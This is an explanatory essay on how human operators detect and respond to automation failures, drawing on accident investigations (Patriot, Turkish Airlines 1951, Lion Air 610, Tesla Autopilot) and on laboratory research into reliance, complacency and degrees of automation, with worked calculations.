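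After the crash, Boeing argued that the instruction did not belong in the pilots' emergency checklists. A checklist has to begin with a fault the crew can readily identify, usually from an alert, and this fault produced no alert. The Dutch Safety Board accepted that the checklists might be the wrong place for the instruction, but thought Boeing should have warned pilots in 2004 by other means, such as a bulletin.

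Boeing did notify airlines of the known facts on 4 March 2009. The Board describes four similar incidents in the following seven months, and in all of them the pilots took over the throttles within ten seconds. They may have reacted quickly because they knew about the accident. But the Heathrow crew had reacted just as fast without any notice, and there are too few incidents to tell.

### Lion Air flight 610, 2018

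Lion Air flight 610 was the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in which MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. It crashed into the sea after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes a repair made the day before. The speed and altitude displays had been faulty for several flights, so engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. MCAS took data only from this sensor, according to *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*, a summary of the investigation.

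The next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, had the same false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings as the accident flight, and MCAS kept trimming the nose down. The crew stopped it by flipping the switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser trim, and landed in Jakarta.

The crew reported some of the malfunctions but left out the stall warning and their use of the cutout switches. The aircraft lacked an alert for disagreement between its two angle-of-attack sensors, so they could not report that alert. KNKT found that only the maintenance procedure for that alert would have fixed the fault. The aircraft took off again the next morning with the same sensor. The voice recorder picked up no discussion of the previous problems in the new crew's briefing.

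The flight recorder shows how regular the failure was. KNKT's timeline lists 17 activations of MCAS in a little over four minutes, about 16 seconds apart on average, and the crew trimmed the nose back up after every one. They could evidently feel what the aircraft was doing, but they did not recognise it as a runaway stabiliser, the fault the cutout switches are meant for. The first officer was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist and then reading it aloud, while several alerts were active and air traffic control kept giving the crew new headings.

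The flap position was also a clue. MCAS operates only when the flaps are fully retracted, and the first long burst of nose-down trim began as they reached that position. The crew extended the flaps again, and the repeated activations began when the crew later retracted them. Someone reading the recorder data afterwards can see that leaving the flaps out would have kept MCAS off. The pilots had little chance of working that out, because MCAS was in neither the flight manual nor their training, and other, mostly shorter bursts of automatic trim had continued while the flaps were out.

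The Denpasar crew's success shows that pilots could stop MCAS without knowing it existed, because the switches work for any runaway trim. We can't tell from one success and one failure how likely a typical crew was to manage it. KNKT named nine contributing factors (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019), and a different outcome on one flight is weak evidence about any of them. Another 737 MAX with a false angle-of-attack reading crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. By then Boeing had issued a bulletin to pilots and the US aviation regulator had issued an emergency directive (KNKT reprints both), so telling operators about the failure had not been enough to prevent a second crash.

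### Tesla Autopilot, 2016 to 2024

Tesla's Autopilot combines a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must supervise both at all times. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in August 2021 after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. It stepped up the inquiry in June 2022, having found that people were using Autopilot in areas where its capabilities were limited (Fortune, 2022).

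NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, covers 956 crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault, the data were too thin or Autopilot was not in use. It sorted the other 467 into three types:

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
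| The car lost grip and left the road, for example in the wet | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road | 111 | 0 |

In a typical frontal crash, Autopilot did not respond to an obstacle and the driver was not paying attention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of these crashes. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was at least ten, and less than two seconds in only eight. In 82% of the 135 incidents where the agency could establish the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

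These figures are strong evidence that the drivers were not watching the road, but they show less exactly how much time a driver had to recognise that the automation had failed. A driver who sees a stopped fire engine five seconds ahead, in a car that normally brakes for obstacles, may use part of that time finding out that the car won't brake this time. Autopilot was little help, since in 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles it gave up control less than a second before impact on average, according to an NHTSA document quoted in TweakTown's *Damning report claims Tesla shuts off Autopilot right before a crash*.

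The accidental overrides are a case of mode confusion. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed while nobody was steering it. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened within five seconds of the override. Drivers could anticipate the slippery roads more easily, since they can usually see rain and Tesla recommended against using the system in such conditions.

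Similar crashes had happened before the investigation began. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S hit a tractor-trailer that was crossing its path at a junction. NHTSA looked into it and closed the case without identifying a defect trend, though it said this was not a finding that no defect existed. In July 2023 a Model Y hit a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Virginia. The two cars were eight model years apart, so the technical causes may differ, but the drivers faced similar situations.

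Tesla was in a better position than any driver to see the pattern because its cars send it data, but the data had large gaps. Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that police report. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not been notified of through this channel. Drivers knew they were supposed to supervise the car, but NHTSA thought the design worked against that instruction. Autosteer resisted a driver's attempts to adjust the steering and then switched off, whereas the competing systems NHTSA tested allowed the correction and then resumed.

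In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to drivers and reduce mode confusion. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened a recall query to assess whether the remedy worked. In October 2024 it opened a separate investigation into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more extensive driver assistance system, after four crashes in poor visibility from sun glare, fog or airborne dust. A driver can see this failure condition, and the agency set out to examine whether the software could detect it and respond appropriately.

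### What could the operators have recognised in time?

It is fairer to judge whether operators knew the pattern using only what they could see and had been told before the harm was done, because after an accident it is easy to pick out the one relevant reading among dozens.

| Case | Failure condition | Could the operators see it? | Who had met the failure before | What the operators had been told |
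|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | More than about 20 hours of running, against a Scud | Yes, by logging the hours | Israeli forces, the Patriot Project Office | That "very long run times" could shift the range gate |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | A false height near zero from the left altimeter | Yes, on the captain's display | Two earlier crews, other airlines, Boeing | Nothing about the link to the autothrottle |
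| Lion Air 610 | A false angle of attack with the flaps up and the autopilot off | Only its effects | The previous day's crew | Nothing about MCAS |
| Tesla Autopilot | An obstacle it did not respond to, a slippery road or an unnoticed override | Obstacles and wet roads usually, overrides often not | Other drivers, Tesla, NHTSA | To supervise at all times |

At Dhahran and Amsterdam, the operators could observe the failure condition but did not know that it mattered. Knowing one number would have been enough for the Patriot crew, and one sentence about the left altimeter might have been enough for the pilots. The Lion Air crew had a harder task because they could observe only the effects and would have had to recognise them as a runaway stabiliser.

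In principle, a Tesla driver needs to know the failure pattern less than the other operators did, because someone who constantly watches the road and is ready to brake does not have to know which obstacles Autopilot misses. But the crash data are evidence that many drivers did not supervise this way, and a general instruction to watch for everything gave them no reason to be more careful at the scene of an accident than on an empty motorway.

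Hindsight can be unfair to organisations too. Boeing receives about 400,000 technical reports a year. In 2008 only 15 described a false radio height that had affected the automatic flight system of this generation of 737s, and only two of those involved retard flare. Still, Boeing had discussed this exact failure in 2004, and the Dutch Safety Board argues convincingly that it should have sent pilots a bulletin even if the risk was small. The Army's mistake at Dhahran is harder to excuse. The Patriot Project Office had the Israeli measurement two weeks before the attack, and needed only to multiply eight hours by two and a half to estimate when the system would fail.

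The Denpasar, Heathrow and Damascus crews were also operators. Each learned something the next crew needed and left it out of the record. Incentives and procedures were part of the reason, since a fault that disappears on the ground is awkward to report, and a crew that has landed safely may see little to report.

### The failures that did not become accidents

These four cases don't show how often operators cope when automation fails. They are included because people died, and someone who catches a failure in time is seldom the subject of an inquiry. NHTSA's crash files have the same limitation, because they leave out the drivers who did brake for the fire engine.

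The Dutch report also describes six similar occurrences that ended in a safe landing. These cases can't show how often crews land safely when the fault occurs, because two came from the recorder of the aircraft that crashed and the other four came to the Board's attention only after the accident. Boeing estimated that in 2008 one of the two altimeters gave a false height without a failure warning 456 times across the fleet, but most of these errors probably had no effect on the autothrottle, so the figure doesn't measure how often crews had to step in.

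A failure can also be common and visible without leading to many accidents. After complaints of phantom braking in Teslas, NHTSA opened an inquiry but closed it citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". Perhaps drivers handled the braking well, or usually had nobody close behind them. To find out, investigators would need a record of every occurrence, including the harmless ones. The flight data Turkish Airlines already collected came close to such a record for its altimeters, but the airline did not use those data as a primary source for maintenance.

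## How much does a team gain by knowing where its automation fails?

An operator who knows that an aid does badly in fog still has to decide what to do on a foggy day. Ignoring the aid helps only if the operator can do the task better alone.

### The rule for a single case

When a vessel appears on the screen, the operator can accept the aid's recommendation or classify the vessel alone. If all errors are equally bad and classifying takes no effort, the operator should accept the recommendation, regardless of the aid's overall reliability, whenever R(c), the aid's reliability in the current condition, is higher than a, the operator's own accuracy in that condition.

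Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, add costs to this comparison. A correct decision earns 1 and an error costs β. Doing the task oneself costs a further λ in time and effort, whether or not the answer is right. Accepting the recommendation is then worth R(c) − (1 − R(c))β on average, and working alone is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. The operator should accept when the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

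R(c) ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

Because judging for oneself takes effort, it is sensible to accept advice somewhat worse than one's own judgement, but less so as errors become more serious. For example, the fog aid is right for about 60% of vessels in fog, and an operator might be right for about 80% of them. If an error loses as much as a correct decision gains, taking over in fog is worthwhile only if avoiding the effort is worth less than 0.4 of a correct decision. If an error loses nine times as much, taking over is worthwhile as long as avoiding the effort is worth less than two correct decisions.

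This formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they often are not. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a more general criterion, which compares the expected loss from a person's errors with that from a machine's. Each expected loss depends on the rates of misses and false alarms, how bad each kind of error is, and how often the event to be detected occurs.

Suppose an aid tells a patrol boat which vessels to inspect. One vessel in ten is smuggling, and missing a smuggler is as bad as making 20 needless inspections. In fog, the aid misses 30% of smugglers and flags 5% of honest vessels, while the operator misses 10% and flags 25%. Per 1,000 foggy vessels, the aid makes 75 errors and the operator makes 235. But the aid's errors do as much harm as 645 needless inspections, and the operator's do only as much as 425, so the operator should decide in fog despite being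 wrong about three times as often.

### The fog aid, worked through

The effect of knowing the pattern is easiest to see if we count only correct answers. As before, the fog aid is right 97.5% of the time in clear weather (80% of cases) and 60% of the time in fog. We assume its operator is right 80% of the time in both. The table compares the fog aid with one that is also right 90% of the time overall, but is equally reliable in clear weather and fog.

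| Policy | Accuracy with the fog aid | Accuracy with the uniform aid |
|---|---|---|
| Operator classifies every vessel alone | 80% | 80% |
| Operator always follows the aid | 90% | 90% |
| Operator follows the aid only in clear weather | 94% | 88% |

With the fog aid, an operator who takes over in fog raises the team's accuracy to 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.94, which cuts errors from 100 per 1,000 vessels to 60. With the uniform aid, the same policy lowers accuracy to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.88, because the operator replaces advice that is 90% accurate with judgement that is 80% accurate. An operator who knows only that an aid is 90% reliable cannot tell whether taking over in fog will raise or lower the team's accuracy.

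When the operator takes over under a given condition, the team's gain is the share of cases with that condition multiplied by the operator's advantage over the aid in those cases. For the fog aid, the gain is 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.60), or four percentage points. It would be one point in a harbour with fog in 5% of cases and ten points in a harbour with fog in half of them.

### Recognising the failure condition

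Operators will sometimes miss the fog or think they see it when the air is clear enough for the aid. Let h be the hit rate, the share of foggy cases in which the operator recognises fog and takes over. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of clear cases in which the operator takes over by mistake. The team's accuracy is then

0.8 × [(1 − f) × 0.975 + f × 0.80] + 0.2 × [h × 0.80 + (1 − h) × 0.60] = 0.90 + 0.04h − 0.14f

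If the operator recognises 70% of fog cases and wrongly takes over in 10% of clear cases, the team achieves 0.90 + 0.028 − 0.014 = 0.914, or 91.4%. If the false-alarm rate is 20% instead, the loss in clear weather is also 0.028, so the team is back at 90% and gains nothing from knowing about the fog.

False alarms do so much damage because clear weather is four times as common as fog. If the false-alarm rate rose above about 29%, even an operator who never missed fog would do worse than one who always followed the aid. An operator with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would lose about one point in the harbour with 5% fog and gain about six in the harbour with 50%. An operator who moves to a clearer harbour should therefore demand stronger signs of fog before taking over.

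These figures assume that the operator either follows the aid or ignores it, never combining its advice with their own judgement, and that seeing a recommendation does not affect the operator's own answer. They also assume that the operator is no more likely to miss the fog on vessels the aid gets right than on those it gets wrong. If operators mostly miss light fog, in which the aid may do nearly as well as in clear weather, their misses will reduce the team's gain by less than the formula predicts.

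The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the operator is right 80% of the time in all weather, since fog makes ships harder for people to see too. An operator who was right 85% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog would also average 80%, but would gain nothing by taking over in fog, however well they recognised it.

### When person and machine fail on the same cases

A person and a machine can also err on the same cases within a single condition. The aid gets 120 of 200 foggy vessels right, and the operator gets 160. If the operator's 160 include all of the aid's 120, the team can do no better than always using the operator's answer. If the two never err on the same vessel, someone who always knew which answer to believe could get all 200 right. The operator can't tell which answer to believe from the fog alone, so reaching 200 would take further cues, such as the vessel's distance.

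Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this overlap on 3,957 questions like those that arise in checking AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a factual claim is true. For each question, they compared the answer from Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, with the most common answer from three people who worked without help.

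| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. A team that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have been right on 78.0%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 13% of questions, and the team could have reached 87%. Still, people's errors overlapped less with a model's (a correlation of 0.41) than Sonnet's did with those of Google's Gemini (0.60).

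Shi and colleagues could not turn this opportunity into better decisions. They tested rules that chose between the human's and the AI's answer according to how confident each was, in 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination with hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human or the AI alone. Confidence was evidently a poor guide to which answer to believe. A failure condition like fog might be a better guide, but only where the condition separates the cases that clearly.

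Showing people the model's work also seemed to make their errors overlap more with the model's. When Sonnet offered three possible answers with reasons, people were right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, compared with 36.7% without help. They did better with help on the questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause. They also chose tasks that were difficult for both people and models, so the amount of overlap may differ for more reliable automation. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an operator who takes over in fog will judge as well with the aid's answer on the screen as without it.

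*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) gives related evidence from experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's help. In the task with Amazon book reviews, the AI's errors correlated with people's errors much more strongly than in the other tasks, and the AI's help improved people's performance less.

Overlap between a person's errors and the machine's is a bigger problem when the person doesn't know how good the machine is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) models a person who estimates a quantity, sees an AI's estimate, and then decides how far to adjust. Someone who knows exactly how the two estimates relate to the truth can benefit from any new information in the AI's estimate. Someone who knows only that the AI is somewhat informative can still be sure of gaining by moving a little towards its estimate, as long as its errors are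 uncorrelated or negatively correlated with their own.

When the errors are positively correlated, that guarantee holds only if the AI is more informative or the person's own estimate is noisier. Otherwise the person can't be sure whether to move towards or away from the AI's estimate. Byun and Wilder found positive correlations between the errors of people and language models in forecasting and social science data. Asking the models to consider factors others might have missed reduced the correlations but did not consistently eliminate them.

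### Why the most accurate model may not make the best team

If the operator handles the foggy cases alone, the aid's accuracy in fog doesn't affect the team's accuracy. If engineers modify the fog aid so that it is right 99% of the time in clear weather but only 50% in fog, its overall reliability falls from 90% to 89.2%, but the team's accuracy rises from 94% to 95.2%. A different aid that was right 92% of the time in all weather would be more reliable overall than either version, but the team would be right only 92% of the time, because an operator who was right 80% of the time could do no better than always follow the aid.

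Bansal and colleagues tried to train models with this in mind. Their simulated user accepts a recommendation when the model's reported confidence is above the threshold in the reliance rule, and otherwise does the task alone. This user goes by confidence instead of fog, though they note that users may also go by conditions they can see, as when a Tesla driver overrides Autopilot in sun glare. They trained one set of models for accuracy, as is usual, and another for the team's expected utility, which is the average payoff after subtracting penalties for errors and effort.

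The second kind of training often made models less accurate on uncertain cases in exchange for more high-confidence predictions. On hospital data, the accuracy of a simple model that predicted whether patients would die fell from 88.1% to 87.7%, while the team's expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760.

However, expected utility in this calculation depends on the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so it can rise when the model becomes more confident, even if no decision changes. When Bansal and colleagues instead scored decisions as right or wrong, the team's utility on the hospital data fell from 0.800 to 0.765. By this measure, utility improved only on artificial data and not on any of the four real datasets. An exhaustive search on simplified versions of the real datasets found improvements on two of them, both smaller than 0.01.

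The argument is sound, as the fog example shows, but these experiments are weak evidence that training for teamwork improves real decisions. They also used only simulated users, who were equally accurate on every case. In the main experiments, these users never made a mistake when working alone, so overlapping errors could not affect the results.

On the credit risk task, a model that was right 72.9% of the time gave the team an expected utility of 0.487, less than the 0.5 users would have scored alone. Retraining produced a model that was always uncertain and left every decision to the user, which was the best option on this task at that level of user accuracy.

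### How close people come to the best use of an aid

These calculations describe what a team could achieve if its operator used the aid well. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 studies of people working with AI and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives the difference as 0.23 standard deviations.

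*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured how far people using an aid fell short of a calculated ideal. Participants looked at images made of blue and orange dots and judged which colour was more common. The aid gave its judgement before each image appeared. Participants were told that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after each trial whether their answer was correct.

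The researchers measured performance by sensitivity, or d′, which is how well someone tells two kinds of case apart regardless of any tendency to favour one answer. If H is the share of orange images a person calls orange, F is the share of blue images they call orange, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Zero means guessing, and the aid's sensitivity was 3. If the aid and the participant err independently, the best way of combining their evidence gives

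d′ of the ideal team = √(d′ of the participant² + d′ of the aid²)

In the first experiment, participants working alone had a hit rate of 0.82 and a false-alarm rate of 0.14, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 2. The ideal team would therefore have reached about 3.6. Converted into the share of correct answers, assuming equal numbers of blue and orange images, the results were roughly as follows:

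| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participant alone | 84% |
| Participant with the aid | 90% |
| Always following the aid | 93% |
| Ideal combination | 96% |

The aid helped, but participants would have done better by always copying it. Their sensitivity was close to what they would have achieved by following the aid in 93% of disagreements and their own judgment in the rest. But they favoured the aid's answers less strongly than that strategy predicts, so they were probably using a different one.

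The aid in this experiment also gave a rating with every judgement, and the instructions explained that a higher rating meant the judgement was more likely to be right. Given how the researchers generated the ratings, a judgement rated 0.2 had about a 65% chance of being correct, and one rated 2 had a chance of more than 99%. Participants could have trusted the aid when the rating was high and relied more on their own eyes when it was low. Yet the aid improved performance by about as much in a second experiment that had no ratings.

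In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) also tried confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, and performance remained far below the ideal with every format. This suggests that the shortfall was not just due to participants not knowing what the numbers meant as probabilities.

People seem to fall further short of ideal use as an aid gets more accurate. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave participants aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved performance and the 60% aid did not, but participants came close to ideal use only with the 60% aid. For someone with an unaided sensitivity of 2, ideal use of a 60% aid would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point, so ignoring it loses almost no accuracy. Ideal use of a 96% aid would raise the same person's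 accuracy from 84% to about 98%.

In *Leaving money on the table* (2026), Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues found the same pattern with 127 participants and also varied the difficulty of the task. Performance was furthest from ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the situations where people have the most to gain from help.

An aid's reliability affected performance less when it changed from one trial to the next. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 36 students to sort shapes with aids that were right 82% or 50% of the time. Each aid had its own cartoon figure, and each session used only one aid. In a second experiment, the researchers mixed aids of different reliability at random. Performance then depended more on whether the aid's advice was right on that trial. Zhang and colleagues think reliability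 matters less when people have difficulty gathering information about it. An operator whose aid's reliability changes with the weather may have a similar problem.

In the experiments with coloured dots, the researchers drew the aid's errors at random, so nothing in an image could warn a participant that the aid was about to be wrong. In the study by Andrade and colleagues, each participant worked at one level of difficulty with an aid of one overall reliability. These studies therefore did not test how well people use a failure pattern they know. They do suggest that operators will override good advice too often, which in the fog calculation has the same effect as a high false-alarm rate. Knowing that most of the errors happen in fog might make an operator confident enough to accept the aid's advice in clear weather, but testing this would require an experiment that varies the aid's reliability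 with a visible condition.

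## Why did researchers make automation fail at random, and which findings carry over?

The coloured-dot experiments belong to a long line of research in which the automation fails at random. Usually, students do a simplified version of a job they have no experience of, such as classifying ships or watching for aircraft on a collision course. An aid helps them but gives the wrong answer on a fixed number of cases, which the researchers pick at random. In another version, the aid works perfectly for most of the session and then fails once without warning.

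### What the design gains and loses

Placing the aid's failures at random keeps them from clustering in difficult cases. Suppose the aid fails mainly in fog, and participants accept most of its wrong answers. They may have trusted the aid too much, or they may have been unable to see the ships. When failures are random, the cases the aid gets wrong are on average no harder to judge by eye than the ones it gets right. Fixing the number of failures also gives every participant the same amount of bad advice, so researchers can compare an aid that is 85% accurate with one that is 95% accurate without chance variation in the number of errors.

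When failures are random, participants cannot learn when the aid will fail. Random placement makes R(c) equal to R for every condition c, so someone who studies the weather and the type of vessel will predict the aid's errors no better than someone who ignores both. Fixing the total number of failures creates one exception. If an aid must fail 20 times in 200 cases and fails 15 times in the first 100, its failure rate drops from 15% to 5% in the second 100. A participant who knew the quota could use this to predict failures, but automation in service has no such quota.

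Shayne Loft, a psychologist who has run many such experiments, made this criticism in 2024 and included his own work in it. Skraaning and Jamieson quote him as saying that in most studies "the only learnable context for system reliability is the frequency of automation ...". In aviation and defence, Loft had observed people who knew their automation was more reliable in some contexts than in others, and who understood it well enough to predict when they would have to step in. Skraaning and Jamieson report the same experience in nuclear power, and Jamieson says his own experiments have the same limitation. These accounts are experienced researchers' impressions rather than measurements of how well operators predict failures.

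Some laboratory tasks do give failures a visible reason. Loft mentions simulations of managing uncrewed vehicles in which the aid's advice is wrong because the commander's intentions have changed, a vehicle is low on fuel, or there is fog on the route. His criticism therefore applies to the usual practice rather than to every experiment.

### Failures in driving studies

Driving researchers also use few kinds of failure, though mostly a different one. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and classified 93 failure events using Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy. According to the passages Skraaning and Jamieson quote, 82 studies involved unexpected or hidden modes, and 22 involved takeovers that a fault in the automation's logic, program or hardware could have caused. Only two involved systemic failures, such as a fault in a sensor that feeds the automation.

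The review reports 82 as 88% and 22 as 20%, which cannot both be shares of the same total. Of 93 events, 82 would be 88%, but 22 would be 24%. The three counts also add up to 106, so either some studies belong to more than one category or the figures mix studies with events. Of all 164 studies, 82 would be 50% and 22 would be 13%. The main conclusion holds with either total, because two studies are only about 1% of 164 and 2% of 93.

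The result partly contradicts Skraaning and Jamieson, who had suggested that experimenters almost always stage a sudden, unexplained loss of function. But a participant who encounters a hidden mode once during a short simulated drive has little chance to discover the rule behind it, so the failure is effectively random to them.

Kanaan and Donmez suggest several reasons for the lack of variety. Researchers have to guess how future cars will fail, realistic scenarios are expensive to build, and some research questions need only one kind of failure. They also suggest convenience as a reason. de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, had already questioned the standard driving experiment, in which the automation hands control back and researchers measure how well the driver takes over.

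### Complacency

One of the best-known findings from this research is that people monitor automation poorly when its reliability stays the same. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated this in 1993 with a simple flight simulation. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and handled malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

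After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching its misses than those whose system's reliability kept changing. In the first experiment, the constant-reliability group caught roughly a third of the misses and the other group roughly four-fifths. Researchers call this lapse in monitoring complacency. It disappeared when the gauges were the participants' only task, which suggests that participants neglected the gauges because other tasks seemed to need more attention, not simply because they trusted the system too much.

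The 1993 result only partly supports the idea that operators will stay alert when automation has a visible failure condition. The reliability of such automation changes, but it can also stay constant for long periods. The fog aid might go three months without fog, and complacency could develop during that time as it did in the laboratory. The experiment doesn't show whether the arrival of fog would end that complacency, because its participants had no sign that the reliability was about to change.

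The finding that tasks compete for attention should carry over whatever the pattern of failures, since an operator who knows about fog still cannot look at two screens at once. But an operator who knows the pattern can check more of the errors in the same time. In the earlier example, fog accounts for 20% of the fog aid's cases and 80% of its errors. If an operator has time to check only one case in five, checking at random will cover 20% of the errors, while checking the foggy cases will cover 80%. If failures are random, no way of choosing cases will cover more than 20% of the errors on average.

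This also changes what counts as complacency. An operator who hardly checks the fog aid on clear days would look complacent by the standards of the 1993 experiment, but may be saving attention for the cases that need it. A researcher would have to compare how often the operator checks in clear weather and in fog, because a careless operator and a well-informed one could have the same average rate.

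### The first failure

People often miss the first failure of an aid that has always worked, but get better at detecting later ones. Molloy and Parasuraman pointed out in 1996 that most experiments contain many failures in a single session, which makes them a poor guide to workplaces where automation almost never fails. By the third or fourth failure, participants know that the aid makes mistakes and are suspicious of it, so their performance is weak evidence of how well an unsuspecting operator would monitor it.

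Researchers who want to study unsuspecting people can stage only one failure per participant. Each person supplies a single observation, a hit or a miss, so the experiment needs many people. This is another reason to use students instead of controllers or pilots.

Loft accepts that his two criticisms conflict. He wants experiments in which people can learn to predict failures, which takes repetition, but he also wants failures to be as rare as they are in modern workplaces.

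A visible condition should weaken the first-failure effect if operators already know that the aid is less reliable under that condition. An operator who has been told that the aid tends to fail in fog has a reason to be suspicious before it makes any mistakes. This is an inference, since the classic experiments gave participants no such condition. For an operator who doesn't know the pattern, the first failure in fog should be as surprising as a random one. The crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, for example, didn't know the pattern in their altimeter's failures.

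The pattern might matter more for what the operator does after the first failure. From a random failure, the operator can learn only that the aid is somewhat less reliable than it seemed, whereas after a failure in fog, the operator could become wary in fog and stay confident on clear days. But a single error fits many explanations. If the aid misidentified a tanker on a foggy evening, the cause could have been the fog, the darkness or the type of ship, and an operator who picks the wrong one will distrust the aid on the wrong occasions.

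### The lumberjack effect

The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from sensing to deciding to acting. A collision aid for air traffic control, for example, might only collect radar data, or it might also work out which aircraft are in conflict, recommend a new course, or send the aircraft onto that course itself.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined fewer than 20 experiments that varied the degree of automation and measured performance both when the automation worked and when it failed. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell. But people coped worse when the automation failed, and their situation awareness, or understanding of what was happening and what would happen next, declined. Wickens called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

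Researchers usually explain the fall in three ways. People monitor highly automated systems less, they lose track of the situation because they are not acting on it, and over time they lose the skill to do the task by hand. A student who learned the task an hour ago has little skill to lose, so most laboratory experiments can test only the first two explanations.

An air traffic control experiment published in 2025 shows that factors other than the degree of automation also matter. Each of the 192 participants used one or both of two aids and encountered a single failure. The lower-degree aid highlighted pairs of aircraft that were in conflict or would pass close by, and participants had to resolve the conflicts themselves. The higher-degree aid resolved conflicts automatically.

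| Aids available | What failed | Share of participants who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

When only the resolving aid failed, participants who also had working highlights detected the problem 23.6 seconds sooner than those without highlights. But when the highlights failed, participants who had only that aid, and therefore the lower degree of automation, missed the failure far more often than the baseline group. A simple version of the lumberjack effect predicts the opposite. The researchers think participants relied on the highlights to show them where to look, so they rarely examined aircraft pairs that were not highlighted.

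If the groups were equal in size, each had 48 people, so the difference of 8 percentage points is about four people and the difference of 42 is about twenty. The harm from missing highlights is therefore much better established than the benefit of working ones.

A visible failure condition should not change the routine half of the lumberjack effect, because an aid that does more work saves effort on every case it handles correctly. The other half, worse performance when the aid fails, probably depends more on the pattern. Someone who sees fog coming can start following the traffic before the aid fails, which should reduce the loss of awareness. The effect on skill is more complicated, because an operator who always takes over in fog gets regular practice in fog but none on clear days, and may do badly if the aid ever fails in clear weather. The experiments in the meta-analysis did not test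 either inference.

A visible condition also allows the operator to change the degree of automation instead of choosing one degree for every case. Let q be the share of cases in which the automation fails, B the benefit of a higher degree when it works, and L the extra loss when it fails. The average gain from the higher degree is

gain = (1 − q) × B − q × L

Suppose the higher degree of automation saves one minute on each routine case, adds 30 minutes to each case where it fails, and fails in 2% of cases. It saves an average of 0.38 minutes per case (0.98 − 0.60). If the failures are random, nobody can increase this saving by choosing when to use it.

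Suppose the same failures are concentrated in fog, which accounts for 10% of cases. The automation fails in 15.5% of foggy cases and 0.5% of clear ones, so the overall rate is still 2%. The higher degree now saves about 0.85 minutes per clear case but loses about 3.8 minutes per foggy case. An operator who uses it only in clear weather saves 0.76 minutes per case on average, twice as much as before. This assumes that the operator always recognises fog and that switching adds no time.

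### The nuclear plant study

Most participants in the studies behind the lumberjack effect were novices doing simple tasks, so Jamieson and Skraaning tested whether it also occurs with professionals. They prefer experiments in complex, realistic settings and are wary of models whose predictive value they consider questionable. In their 2020 study, eight crews of three professional operators worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. Each crew completed four scenarios, and the operating procedures were automated to a different degree in each.

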